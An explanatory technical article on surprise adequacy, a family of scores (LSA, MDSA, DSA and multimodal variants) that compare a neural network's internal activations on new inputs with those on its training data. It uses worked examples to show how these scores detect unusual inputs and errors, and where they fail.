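# Detecting defects in neural networks by comparing their internal activity on test and training inputs

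## Why compare a network's internal activity with its training

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Developers supply examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network produces the right outputs for those examples. This makes a network hard to test, because it has no human-written rules to inspect and nobody can try every possible input.

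Some testing methods compare the values that a network's internal units produce for a new input with the values they produce for the training examples. A large difference suggests that the network is working outside what its training covered. Researchers have treated this difference as a warning of wrong answers, manipulated inputs and faults in the network itself. These are separate problems, and a method that detects one often gets credit for detecting another.

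### From pixels to probabilities

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) trained a small network, with five layers and 320 units, to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. A unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by its connection strengths, or weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's *activation* for that image. Units in the next layer do the same with these activations. In image networks, the early layers detect edges and colours, and the later ones combine them into larger parts such as noses or wheels, as *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes.

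The last layer of the digit classifier produces ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with three classes. Raising *e* to the scores 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

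Training starts from arbitrary weights. The procedure runs the network on a labelled image, compares the output with the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The images used this way are the training set. Developers hold back other labelled images as a test set, which plays no part in setting the weights and so gives a fair estimate of accuracy on new images from the same source. Kim and colleagues used 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their classifier got 99.31% of the test images right and misclassified 69 ordinary digits.

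### The activation trace and the reference set

Choose some units of the network and put them in a fixed order, $N = (n_1, \dots, n_k)$. Write $\alpha_n(x)$ for the activation of unit $n$ on input $x$. The *activation trace* of $x$ over $N$ is the vector

$$\alpha_N(x) = (\alpha_{n_1}(x), \alpha_{n_2}(x), \dots, \alpha_{n_k}(x)).$$

The trace of an input is a list of $k$ numbers, or a point in a space with $k$ dimensions. Running the network on a set of inputs gives a cloud of these points. The *reference set* is the set of inputs whose cloud defines normal behaviour, usually the training set or a sample of it. For the digit classifier, the full cloud is 50,000 points with 320 coordinates each. Recording it takes no special machinery, since the network computes every activation anyway. A *surprise score* is any number that measures how far the trace of a new input lies from the traces of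 the reference set.

The choice of units and the choice of reference set both matter. Kim and colleagues assume that the traces over all units capture the network's behaviour completely, but they used a single layer for one of their two scores because the full calculation was infeasible. When they test a classifier, they compare each new input only with the training inputs that the network puts in the same class. A sloppy 7 may not stand out among all the training digits, since it resembles many of the 1s, but it may still be unusual among the images that the network labels 7.

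### Why an unfamiliar trace might mean trouble

Training corrects a network's weights only for errors on the training examples. Those weights also determine what the network does on other inputs, but no one has checked that behavior. In a plain layered network, the layers after a given middle layer receive only that layer's activations (its trace). If an input's trace is close to many training traces, the later layers do a calculation much like those they did during training, when a wrong output would have led to a correction. No such corrections were made near a trace that is far from all the training traces, so failures should be more common among inputs with distant traces.

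The inference from unfamiliarity to error is weak, because networks are often right on inputs that differ from their training examples, which is what makes them useful. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a geometric result that, in spaces with as many dimensions as those of images, even ordinary test images fall outside the convex hull of the training set, the region reachable by blending training images. By that standard, a classifier is extrapolating on practically every image it gets, yet it can still be right 99% of the time. Unfamiliarity is therefore a matter of degree, and only experiments can show whether errors become more common as it increases, and at what point.

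A network can still misclassify an input whose internal activity is close to the training traces. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds for monitors that measure this closeness, points out that training sets often contain images that the trained classifier still gets wrong. A new input may produce activity very similar to that of one of these images.

### Unusual inputs, failures and defects

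An *unusual input* is one that differs markedly from the reference set. The clearest kind is an out-of-distribution input, which comes from a different source or process than the training data, such as a letter given to a digit classifier. A *failure* is a wrong or unacceptable output on one input. A *defect* is a property of the model, its data or its design that causes failures. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a machine learning bug in much the same way and notes that it may be in the data, the training code or the underlying software library.

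A network can classify an unusual input correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. At the strongest setting, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%, but it still labelled one glaring picture of a cat correctly. A monitor that rejected this picture as unusual would have discarded a correct prediction.

The same network mislabelled a frog in an ordinary, unaltered photograph, and it is unknown whether a defect caused the failure. A network may also fail without having a defect. For example, it might read a handwritten 4 whose upper strokes almost meet as a 9. If the training set contains many similar digits and people disagree about them, there may be nothing in the network for a developer to repair.

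A network can also have a defect that ordinary inputs don't reveal. Pei and colleagues describe a classifier of faces and cars that mistakes a face for a car if the nose is red. They compare it with a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number, which random testing will almost never produce. The classifier may answer correctly every time until it is given a face with a red nose.

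Guérin and colleagues formally distinguish unusual inputs from failures. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the *scope* of the model is the set of inputs for which $f(x) = \Omega(x)$. The scope is specific to one network and will probably change if the weights do, whereas the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs depends only on the task and the training data. A surprise score also depends on the network, because it is calculated from the activations, but the calculation doesn't use the correct answer for the new input. A high score is therefore direct evidence that an input is unusual *for this network*, but someone has to check the answer before claiming a failure. Claiming a defect requires finding a cause, and the best evidence for a cause is that the failures go away when a developer changes it.

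Engineers who build safety monitors similarly distinguish between risky inputs and actual failures. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call inputs that could cause failures "data threats". They note that many threats cause no failure, because models can be robust to difficult inputs. They also allow for failures whose causes don't correspond to anything in the input.

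### Why the comparison happens inside the network

Pixel distance has little to do with what a picture shows, so comparing the inputs themselves pixel by pixel would be simpler but less informative. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel, and one tinted. All three are exactly the same pixel distance from the original, although the shifted copy is practically the same picture and the covered one has lost part of the face. Raw text has the same problem, because two sentences can mean the same thing with almost no words in common, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing any other word.

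Distances between a network's activations capture differences in image content that pixel distance misses. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgments of image similarity, most of them choices about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Distances computed from the activations of trained networks agreed with these judgments far better than standard image-comparison formulas did. Networks with random weights did much worse, so the advantage comes largely from training. However, matching human judgments of similarity is not the same as predicting a network's errors.

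A more direct reason to examine internal activity is that a network's answer can depend only on information that its early layers extract and keep. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies this idea to a network that helps aircraft land. It describes images that look valid and produce a numerically confident output, even though the internal features that the network's final stage relies on are missing. Checking only the image or only the output would not reveal the problem.

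Comparing internal activity can miss unusual inputs if the network hasn't learned the features that distinguish such inputs from its training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs doesn't need features that distinguish animals from aeroplanes, so an aeroplane may produce a trace that looks like a typical dog's. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between activations to try to detect pictures of dogs. The dogs' traces overlapped heavily with the cats', and the method did barely better than chance.

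### Why confidence alone can miss an unfamiliar input

The probability attached to a network's output can stay high on strange inputs because of how softmax computes it. The probabilities must add up to one, and there is no option for "none of these". Softmax also uses only the differences between scores, so the output doesn't show whether an input scored low for every class. For example, scores of −10, −8.1 and −14.9 give exactly the same probabilities as the 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 of the lecture example.

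Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying all the numbers in almost any input by a large enough factor makes a network built from ReLU units give one class a probability close to 1. The proof requires a mild condition on the weights. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula within each. As the factor grows, the input eventually stays in one region, where each class score changes at its own constant rate. The score with the highest rate pulls further ahead of the others, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

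Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images, but digit classifiers have also given high confidence to images unlike their training data. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an average confidence of 82% on images from EMNIST, a collection that includes handwritten letters. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to their own digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%, compared with 86% on the real digits it misread.

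### Scoring the scores

Confidence is still useful despite those averages. A detector can work well even if its scores mean nothing in themselves, as long as abnormal inputs score higher than normal ones. The usual measure of how well a detector ranks inputs this way is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of abnormal inputs the detector catches against the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

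Suppose three normal inputs have surprise scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two abnormal inputs have scores of 3 and 5. There are six ways to pair an abnormal input with a normal one. The 5 is higher than all three normal scores, and the 3 is higher than the 1 and the 2 but lower than the 4. The abnormal input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that normal inputs tend to score higher than abnormal ones.

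Hendrycks and Gimpel found that low confidence separated their digit classifier's errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.97, and noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. A surprise score, which takes more work to compute, has to be judged against these results.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when abnormal inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is abnormal, a detector whose threshold catches 90% of abnormal inputs and flags 5% of normal ones will, out of 10,000 inputs, catch 9 of the 10 abnormal ones and raise about 500 false alarms. AUROC also depends on what the experimenter counts as abnormal, so the same score can have quite different AUROCs for out-of-distribution inputs and for wrong answers. To calculate an AUROC for a defect, someone must first decide which inputs the defect affects.

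### Where the idea came from

Software testers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that a set of tests runs at least once. Instructions that no test has run may contain a bug. Code coverage doesn't work well for neural networks because they run essentially the same instructions on every input, and what they have learned is stored in their weights. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly picked input was enough to reach 100% code coverage. They proposed counting active units instead of instructions and named this measure neuron coverage.

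Kim and colleagues objected that a count of activated units reveals little about any individual input. Some inputs activate more units than others, and it is unclear why that should make them better tests. The count also doesn't measure how far an activation goes beyond the range seen in training. They proposed that a test set should be diverse relative to the training data, since a network is more likely to go wrong on inputs unlike those it was trained on. They named their measure surprise adequacy, after the software testing term for a criterion of whether a set of tests is good enough. In their view, more surprise is not always better. A traffic sign would score as extremely surprising for a classifier of animal photographs, but its developers would learn almost nothing from the test. They argued that a good test set should range from inputs close to the training data to inputs far from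 it.

*ADEPT* (2026), a tool that gathers many such test criteria in one framework, still extracts activation traces to compute both of Kim and colleagues' original scores. The scores now have uses beyond their original purpose. A monitor can compute a surprise score while a system is running and pass unfamiliar inputs to a person or a backup system. Developers who have a million unlabelled images and the budget to label a thousand can use the scores to choose which thousand. A test team can check whether its test set includes unfamiliar inputs or only repeats easy ones. When a model keeps failing, engineers can compare traces from the failures with traces from training to look for the layer, units or missing data responsible.

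## Scores based on how rare an activation trace is

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), one of the two scores that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how rare a trace is. It uses the training traces to estimate the density of normal traces in each part of the space, and gives a new input a high score if its trace lies where that density is low.

The calculation comes from security research. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) used it in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They estimated densities in the last hidden layer, just before the class scores, because they expected each class to have a simpler shape there than in pixel space. Kim and colleagues adapted the method to testing and also tried it on other layers.

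### From traces to a score

To compute LSA, a tester runs every training input through the network and records the activations of one layer. The tester then drops units whose activations barely change across training inputs, because they add little information and can make the later arithmetic fail. Kim and colleagues drop a unit if its variance, the average squared difference from its mean, is below 0.00001. However, if a unit that stayed at zero throughout training becomes active on a new input, that is strong evidence that the input is unfamiliar, and the filter discards it.

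The remaining activations go into a kernel density estimate. This serves the same purpose as a histogram but gives a smooth curve. It places a small bell curve, called a kernel, over each training trace and averages the heights of all the bells at the point of interest. With $n$ training traces, the estimated density at a new input $x$ and its score are

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_H\big(\alpha_N(x) - \alpha_N(x_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(x).$$

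Here $K_H$ is a Gaussian kernel, and the matrix $H$ sets its width in each direction. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the score rise as the density falls.

Suppose a layer has a single unit, the three training inputs have activations 0, 1 and 2, and the kernel has standard deviation 1. At a distance $u$ from its centre, the kernel's height is $e^{-u^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. For a new input with activation 1, the three kernels contribute 0.242, 0.399 and 0.242. Their average is 0.294, so the LSA is $-\log 0.294$, or about 1.22. For a new input with activation 5, the nearest training trace is 3 away and contributes 0.0044, while the other two contribute almost nothing. The average is about 0.0015, and the LSA is about 6.49.

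These scores have no natural zero or upper limit. A density can exceed 1 where many traces lie close together, and its negative logarithm is then below zero. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) uses a range from −180 to 2,000 for a digit classifier and from −70 to 0 for a network that steers a car. An LSA of 50 would be well within the first network's range but above the second's. A score of 2,000 corresponds to a density of $e^{-2000}$, far smaller than any positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store, so a program has to work with logarithms throughout.

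### The width of the kernels

The bandwidth is the standard deviation of the kernels, and it can affect the score more than the data does. In the example, reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.1 raises the LSA of an activation of 1.5, which is halfway between two training values, from 1.28 to 11.5. An activation of 1 has an LSA of −0.29 at this narrower bandwidth. A bandwidth of 10 gives activations of 1 and 5 nearly the same LSA, 3.22 and 3.30. Feinman and colleagues show both problems on data with two humps, where narrow kernels produce a spiky curve full of gaps and wide kernels blur the humps together. More training data allows narrower kernels because the gaps between traces shrink.

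Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth with Scott's rule, the default in SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python. The rule multiplies the spread of the data in every direction by

$$n^{-1/(d+4)},$$

where $n$ is the number of traces and $d$ the number of units. The activations 0, 1 and 2 have a sample standard deviation of 1, so Scott's rule would give them a bandwidth of $3^{-1/5}$, or 0.80.

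When there are many units, the factor shrinks very slowly as the amount of data grows. The digit classifier in the 2023 article has 128 units in its last hidden layer, and 120 of them pass the variance filter. With about 5,000 training images per digit, the factor is $5000^{-1/124}$, or 0.93. Every kernel is therefore almost as wide as the whole cloud of traces for that digit, and the estimate retains little of the cloud's finer structure.

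### Why many units cause trouble

The score is slow to compute because the sum in the formula runs over every training trace, and the program has to repeat it for every new input. In the 2023 experiments, Kim and colleagues cut the time for the digit classifier from 84 seconds to 12 by using a random 10% of the training inputs. The resulting order of test inputs had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the order from the full training set, where 1 would mean an identical order.

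The sample has to be random. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) considered thinning out training traces that nearly duplicate one another, but rejected this for LSA. Near-duplicates make a region dense, so removing them would distort the density LSA is supposed to measure.

Numerical failure is harder to avoid. The estimate uses the covariance matrix of the traces, a table of how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. The calculation has to invert this matrix, which is impossible if there is a direction in which the traces don't vary. SciPy's estimator doesn't support data confined to a lower-dimensional subspace, according to its documentation. Two units that always rise and fall in exact proportion are enough to cause this, and if both vary a lot, filtering out low-variance units won't remove either one.

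Having too few traces has the same effect. One of the networks in the 2023 article classifies photographs into 100 classes, with 500 training images per class and 64 units in the chosen layer. LSA worked with the full training set but returned no valid number with a 10% sample. The article doesn't explain this failure, but it follows from the sample size. A 10% sample leaves about 50 traces per class, which span at most 49 dimensions, so a covariance matrix for 64 units has no inverse.

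In the notes to their code, Kim, Feldt and Yoo advise users who get errors about infinite or undefined values to raise the variance threshold, which drops more units. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, instead added a small number to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which makes the matrix invertible but introduces a slight distortion. This eliminated most crashes. In the rare remaining cases, their program returned a surprise of 0. That default is risky for a safety monitor because 0 is near the low end of the scale on many networks, so the input would pass as familiar.

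### Replacing the traces with a mean and a covariance

The Mahalanobis version, MDSA, came out of an industrial project with Hyundai. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) studied a network that assigns a class, such as road, lane marking or vehicle, to every pixel of a camera image. They wanted to predict its performance without labelling every image by hand. Each pixel had its own trace, so the first training set of 16,549 images, at the network's output size of 512 by 336 pixels, produced about 2.8 billion traces. That was too many to compare each new pixel with every training pixel of its class.

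MDSA summarises the traces of a class by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$, then discards the traces themselves. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the new trace to the mean:

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha_N(x)-\mu)^{T}\, S^{-1}\, (\alpha_N(x)-\mu)}.$$

The inverse $S^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the training traces vary along it. Suppose a layer has two units with a mean of 0, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The traces (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. The first is one standard deviation out, since the standard deviation of the first unit is 2, and its MDSA is 1. The second is four standard deviations out, and its MDSA is 4. (The formula printed in the 2023 article omits the inverse, which would swap these two scores. The 2020 version, given here, is correct.)

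The score also depends on how units are correlated. If two units both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The trace (1, −1) therefore scores 4.47, while (1, 1) scores only 1.03, although neither unit is more than one standard deviation from its mean in either trace.

For the 120 usable units of the digit classifier, MDSA stores a mean of 120 numbers and a matrix of 14,400 for each digit, while LSA stores about 600,000 numbers. MDSA scores a new input with a few matrix operations, and the time they take doesn't depend on the size of the training set. In the 2023 experiments, MDSA took 8 seconds on the digit classifier and LSA took 84. On one of the steering networks, MDSA took 0.08 seconds and LSA took 68. MDSA was hardly any faster on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, because most of the time went into running the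 network to record the traces. Both scores took more than four hours.

MDSA is closely related to LSA in spite of the different name. If the training traces follow a single Gaussian distribution with $d$ units, the negative log density of a trace is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MDSA}(x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det S + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

*SNAP-UQ* (2025), a method for estimating uncertainty on very small devices, uses the same identity for the case without correlations. The last two terms are the same for every input compared with the same cloud, so MDSA and the negative log density rank those inputs in the same order. The two rankings can differ when each class has its own cloud. For example, a layer might have one unit whose standard deviation is 0.5 in one class and 2 in another. A trace two standard deviations from its class mean has an MDSA of 2 in either class, but the density in the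 wider class is a quarter of that in the narrower one, so the negative log density is 1.39 higher.

Real traces aren't exactly Gaussian, but the two scores mostly agree. Across six networks in the 2023 article, the rank correlation between LSA and MDSA ranged from 0.67 to 0.94, and Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA as the general default because it takes the least computation. However, MDSA needs the same matrix inverse as LSA, so it is also less reliable when there are few traces. When MDSA used only 10% of the training set, its ranking on the 100-class network had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from the full set, compared with 0.98 or more on the other five networks.

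### Traces that form several clusters

A mean and a covariance describe a single cluster that is densest in the middle. The traces of a ten-class network usually form at least ten clusters, and their overall mean may lie in a gap between them, far from any training trace. A trace at that mean would get the lowest possible MDSA.

Per-class scoring accounts for clusters that correspond to classes by comparing an input only with the training traces of its predicted class. Each class has its own density estimate or its own mean and covariance. LSA also takes less computation this way because each sum covers only one class. However, each estimate is based on fewer traces, which is why the 100-class network had too few. A steering network has no classes to split by, so its traces are treated as one group.

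Clusters can also form within a class. For example, people write a 7 with or without a crossbar, and a network might represent the two forms differently. Suppose one unit's activations for a class form two equal clusters, centred on −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 5.1. MDSA then wrongly gives an activation of 0 a lower score (0) than an activation of 5 (0.98), even though practically no training traces are near 0 and 5 is the centre of a cluster.

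Kim and Yoo, in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, proposed two remedies. (This is Seah Kim, not the Jinhan Kim who led the other papers.) Multimodal LSA, or MLSA, replaces the kernel estimate with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of a few bell curves:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j), \qquad \mathrm{MLSA}(x) = -\log f(x).$$

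Each of the $k$ components has its own weight $w_j$, mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $C_j$, all fitted to the training traces. A kernel estimate is a special case with one component per training trace, all of the same shape and weight.

Multimodal MDSA (MMDSA) first sorts the training traces into $k$ clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each trace to the cluster with the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its cluster. The score of a new trace is its Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster, using that cluster's mean and covariance.

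The table gives the scores for the two-cluster example, treating the clusters as large Gaussian samples. Scott's rule would assign the wide bandwidth of 4.76 to this direction if it were one of 120 units and the class had 5,000 traces.

| Score | Activation 5 (centre of a cluster) | Activation 0 (empty gap) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDSA | 0.98 | 0 |
| LSA, bandwidth 1 | 1.96 | 7.52 |
| LSA, bandwidth 4.76 | 3.08 | 3.03 |
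| MLSA, two components | 1.61 | 13.42 |
| MMDSA, two clusters | 0 | 5 |

LSA can in principle fit separate clusters, but with the wide bandwidth it makes the same mistake as MDSA. SciPy's tutorial *Kernel density estimation* likewise notes that the estimator works best on data with a single peak.

Both remedies need a value for $k$. Kim and Yoo choose it with the silhouette index. For each trace, let $A$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $B$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The index is $(B-A)/\max(A,B)$, so a trace with $A=1$ and $B=4$ has an index of 0.75. They try several values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest average index. Since $B$ requires a second cluster, this procedure cannot select $k=1$, even when a class forms a single cluster.

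### The study of language tasks

Kim and Yoo developed these variants because traces from some language networks looked different from those of image networks. When they projected the traces onto a plane, those of an image classifier formed one compact cluster per class. The traces of a network for named entity recognition, which labels words as people, places, organisations and so on, formed several subgroups under the same label. Kim and Yoo tentatively suggest that this is because words are discrete and their meaning depends on context.

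Traces are also harder to record for text, because sentences vary in length and the scores need traces of equal length. Averaging the activations over all the words would lose the differences between them. For text classification, Kim and Yoo used the layer where the network has already combined the sentence into one representation. For entity recognition, they scored each entity separately. For question answering, where the network picks out a passage containing the answer, they joined the activations for the passage's first and last words.

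Kim and Yoo then sorted test inputs by surprise and found that accuracy fell as surprise rose for most of the text classifiers, even with the ordinary single-cloud scores. The exception was a five-class film review classifier with only 44.6% accuracy. They suspect that it was undertrained or had overfitted, which would make its training traces a poor standard for normal activity.

The single-cloud scores were unreliable for entity recognition. For some labels, LSA failed to separate easy words from hard ones, and for others the order was reversed, with the network doing better on the more surprising words. MLSA corrected some of these cases, including a reversed one. In question answering, one network answered questions with high LSA correctly more often than those with low LSA. The multimodal scores reduced such problems but did not remove them. The evidence is a set of accuracy curves with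 no summary statistic, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

Later results give little reason to use the multimodal scores on ordinary classifiers. Weiss and Tonella compared per-class versions of MDSA, MLSA and MMDSA on three image collections and a set of film reviews, each in an ordinary and a corrupted form, and trained 100 networks for each collection. They measured how early the network's errors appeared when the test inputs were ordered by each score. A multimodal score beat MDSA in only one of the eight comparisons, on corrupted digits, where MLSA reached 69.2% and MDSA 68.6%. A random order would get about 50%. On the uncorrupted film reviews, MDSA reached 65.8%, MMDSA 60.4% and MLSA 56.0%. Splitting by class may already have separated most of the clusters that mattered, and each further split leaves fewer traces for estimating a covariance.

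### Wrong answers with ordinary traces

A density score measures whether a trace is typical of the class the network chose, so it can miss a misclassified input whose trace is typical of the wrong class. Suppose that class A has training activations of 0, 1 and 2, and class B has 10, 11 and 12. An input that belongs to A produces an activation of 11, and the network labels it B. With a bandwidth of 1, its per-class LSA is 1.22, the same as for the most typical member of B. A better density estimate wouldn't help, because the trace is in a dense region of B's activations.

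Feinman and colleagues tracked adversarial digits during an attack that alters an image in many small steps. After each step, they computed one density for the correct class and another for the class that the network finally chose. The density for the correct class fell while the other rose, and they usually crossed at about the point where the prediction changed. The method relies on the altered image's trace stopping short of the wrong class's training traces. Feinman and colleagues warned that it might fail when the trace comes very close to them, so they also ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measured how much its output varied.

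In the 2018 experiments on digits, LSA at the last hidden layer scored one attack's images as *less* surprising than ordinary test images. The AUROC for detecting them was 0.38 at that layer, but above 0.99 at earlier layers. Proximity to the wrong class can't fully explain this, because the result also depended on which units were kept. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test for the 2023 article, the AUROC at the last hidden layer was 0.34 with the usual variance filter and 0.69 with all 128 units. MDSA reached 0.86 on the same layer with the filter.

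## Scores based on the nearest training examples

LSA and MDSA both model the distribution of the training traces and measure how low its density is at a new trace. The other score from 2018, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), uses distances to individual training traces instead. It needs no kernel width and no matrix inverse, so it works on many more units at once. Kim and colleagues computed it over all 320 units of their digit classifier and all 2,208 units of a classifier for CIFAR-10.

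### The ratio of two distances

Suppose the network assigns a new input $x$ to the class $\hat c(x)$. Among the training inputs that the network puts in the same class, the program finds $x_a$, the one whose trace is nearest to the trace of $x$. It then starts from $x_a$, not from $x$, and finds $x_b$, the nearest training input that the network puts in any other class:

$$x_a = \underset{x_i:\ \hat c(x_i) = \hat c(x)}{\arg\min} \lVert \alpha_N(x) - \alpha_N(x_i) \rVert, \qquad x_b = \underset{x_i:\ \hat c(x_i) \neq \hat c(x)}{\arg\min} \lVert \alpha_N(x_a) - \alpha_N(x_i) \rVert.$$

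The score is the ratio of the two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha_N(x) - \alpha_N(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha_N(x_a) - \alpha_N(x_b) \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the distance from the new trace to its own class. The denominator provides a scale, since a distance of 1 is large if the classes are 2 apart but small if they are 100 apart. The division also removes the units, so multiplying every activation by ten leaves the score unchanged. When Kim and colleagues divided the scores into bands, they could use the same upper limit of 2 for DSA on both image classifiers, but for LSA they needed 2,000 on one and 100 on the other.

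In an example layer with two units, the training traces of class A are (1, 1) and (2, 1), those of class B are (6, 1) and (6, 4), and the network labels all three new inputs as A. For a new trace at (3, 1), the nearest A trace is (2, 1), at a distance of 1. The nearest B trace to (2, 1) is (6, 1), at a distance of 4, so the DSA is 1/4 = 0.25. A trace at (4, 3) is 2.83 away from (2, 1) and scores about 0.71. A trace at (2, −9) is 10 away from (2, 1) and scores 2.5.

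Kim and colleagues wanted the score to reflect how close an input is to the boundary between classes, because they considered inputs near boundaries more valuable as tests. DSA only partly does this. Its denominator is a distance measured from $x_a$, not from the new trace, so the direction from $x_a$ to the new trace doesn't affect the score. The traces (4, 1) and (2, 3) are both 2 away from (2, 1), so both score 0.5. But (4, 1) is halfway between the two classes, while (2, 3) is about twice as far from B as from A.

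### When a close neighbour misleads

Suppose an input belongs to B, but its trace is (2, 1.2) and the network labels it A. The nearest A trace is 0.2 away, so the DSA is 0.05, the lowest score in the example, even though the prediction is wrong. Like LSA, DSA misses such errors because the trace is typical of the wrong class.

A low score can also come from a bad training example. Suppose the training set contains a stray A trace at (2, −9), perhaps from a corrupted image. A new trace at (2, −8.5) would then score about 0.05, compared with 2.4 without the stray. Weiss and colleagues warn that an input near noise in the training set wrongly looks unsurprising.

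Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, make the same objection. One of their remedies replaces each single neighbour with the centre of a small neighbourhood of, for instance, 20 training examples. When they used it to find misclassified images, the AUROC rose from 0.976 to 0.997 with the last layer of a digit classifier, and from 0.80 to 0.99 with a network that sorts photographs of metal castings into sound and defective ones. The castings network classified 97.9% of 715 test images correctly, so the larger gain was measured on only about 15 errors.

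Misclassified training examples cause a different problem, because DSA groups training traces by the class the network predicts, not by their true label. Suppose a training image of class B has the trace (2, 1.3) and the network misclassifies it as A. DSA counts it as an A, so the misclassified input at (2, 1.2) now scores 0.02 and looks even more familiar. If DSA grouped traces by true label, the nearest B would be half as far away as the nearest A, which would be a clear warning.

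### Two formulas with one name

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) attributes DSA to Kim and colleagues but gives a different formula, which measures both distances from the new input. Ouyang and colleagues propose the same formula as a deliberate modification, arguing that the original denominator describes the neighbour rather than the input being tested.

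The change reverses the order of two inputs in the example. The trace (4, 3) is 2.83 from the nearest A and 2.24 from the nearest B, so its ratio is 1.26. Any value above 1 means that the nearest training trace belongs to a different class from the one the network chose, which the original score of 0.71 does not show. The trace (2, −9) is 10 from A and 10.8 from B, so its ratio is 0.93, well below its original score of 2.5. As a trace moves away from all the training data, its distances to the two classes become nearly equal, so this ratio approaches 1, whereas the original DSA grows without limit. Anyone comparing published DSA results therefore has to check which formula the program used.

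*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the trust score, which is almost the reciprocal of the modified ratio. It divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class, so a low score is the warning sign. The method groups training examples by their true labels. Before measuring distances, it can discard the fraction of each class's examples that lie in the sparsest regions, which would remove the stray example at (2, −9).

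Jiang and colleagues proved that, given enough data that meets certain assumptions, a sufficiently low trust score implies that the network disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class for the input. The network can disagree with this classifier and still be right, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. Likewise, an error that even the best classifier would make can still have a high trust score. In their experiments, the score beat the network's confidence on data with few dimensions but gave little or no improvement on image collections.

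### Why the ratio needs classes

A steering network outputs an angle, not a class, so there is no other class from which to compute the denominator. The numerator could still be computed, but Kim and colleagues point out that it would be hard to interpret alone. A trace can be some distance from another training trace and still lie in a crowded part of the space, and without a class boundary there is no reference for judging whether that distance is large.

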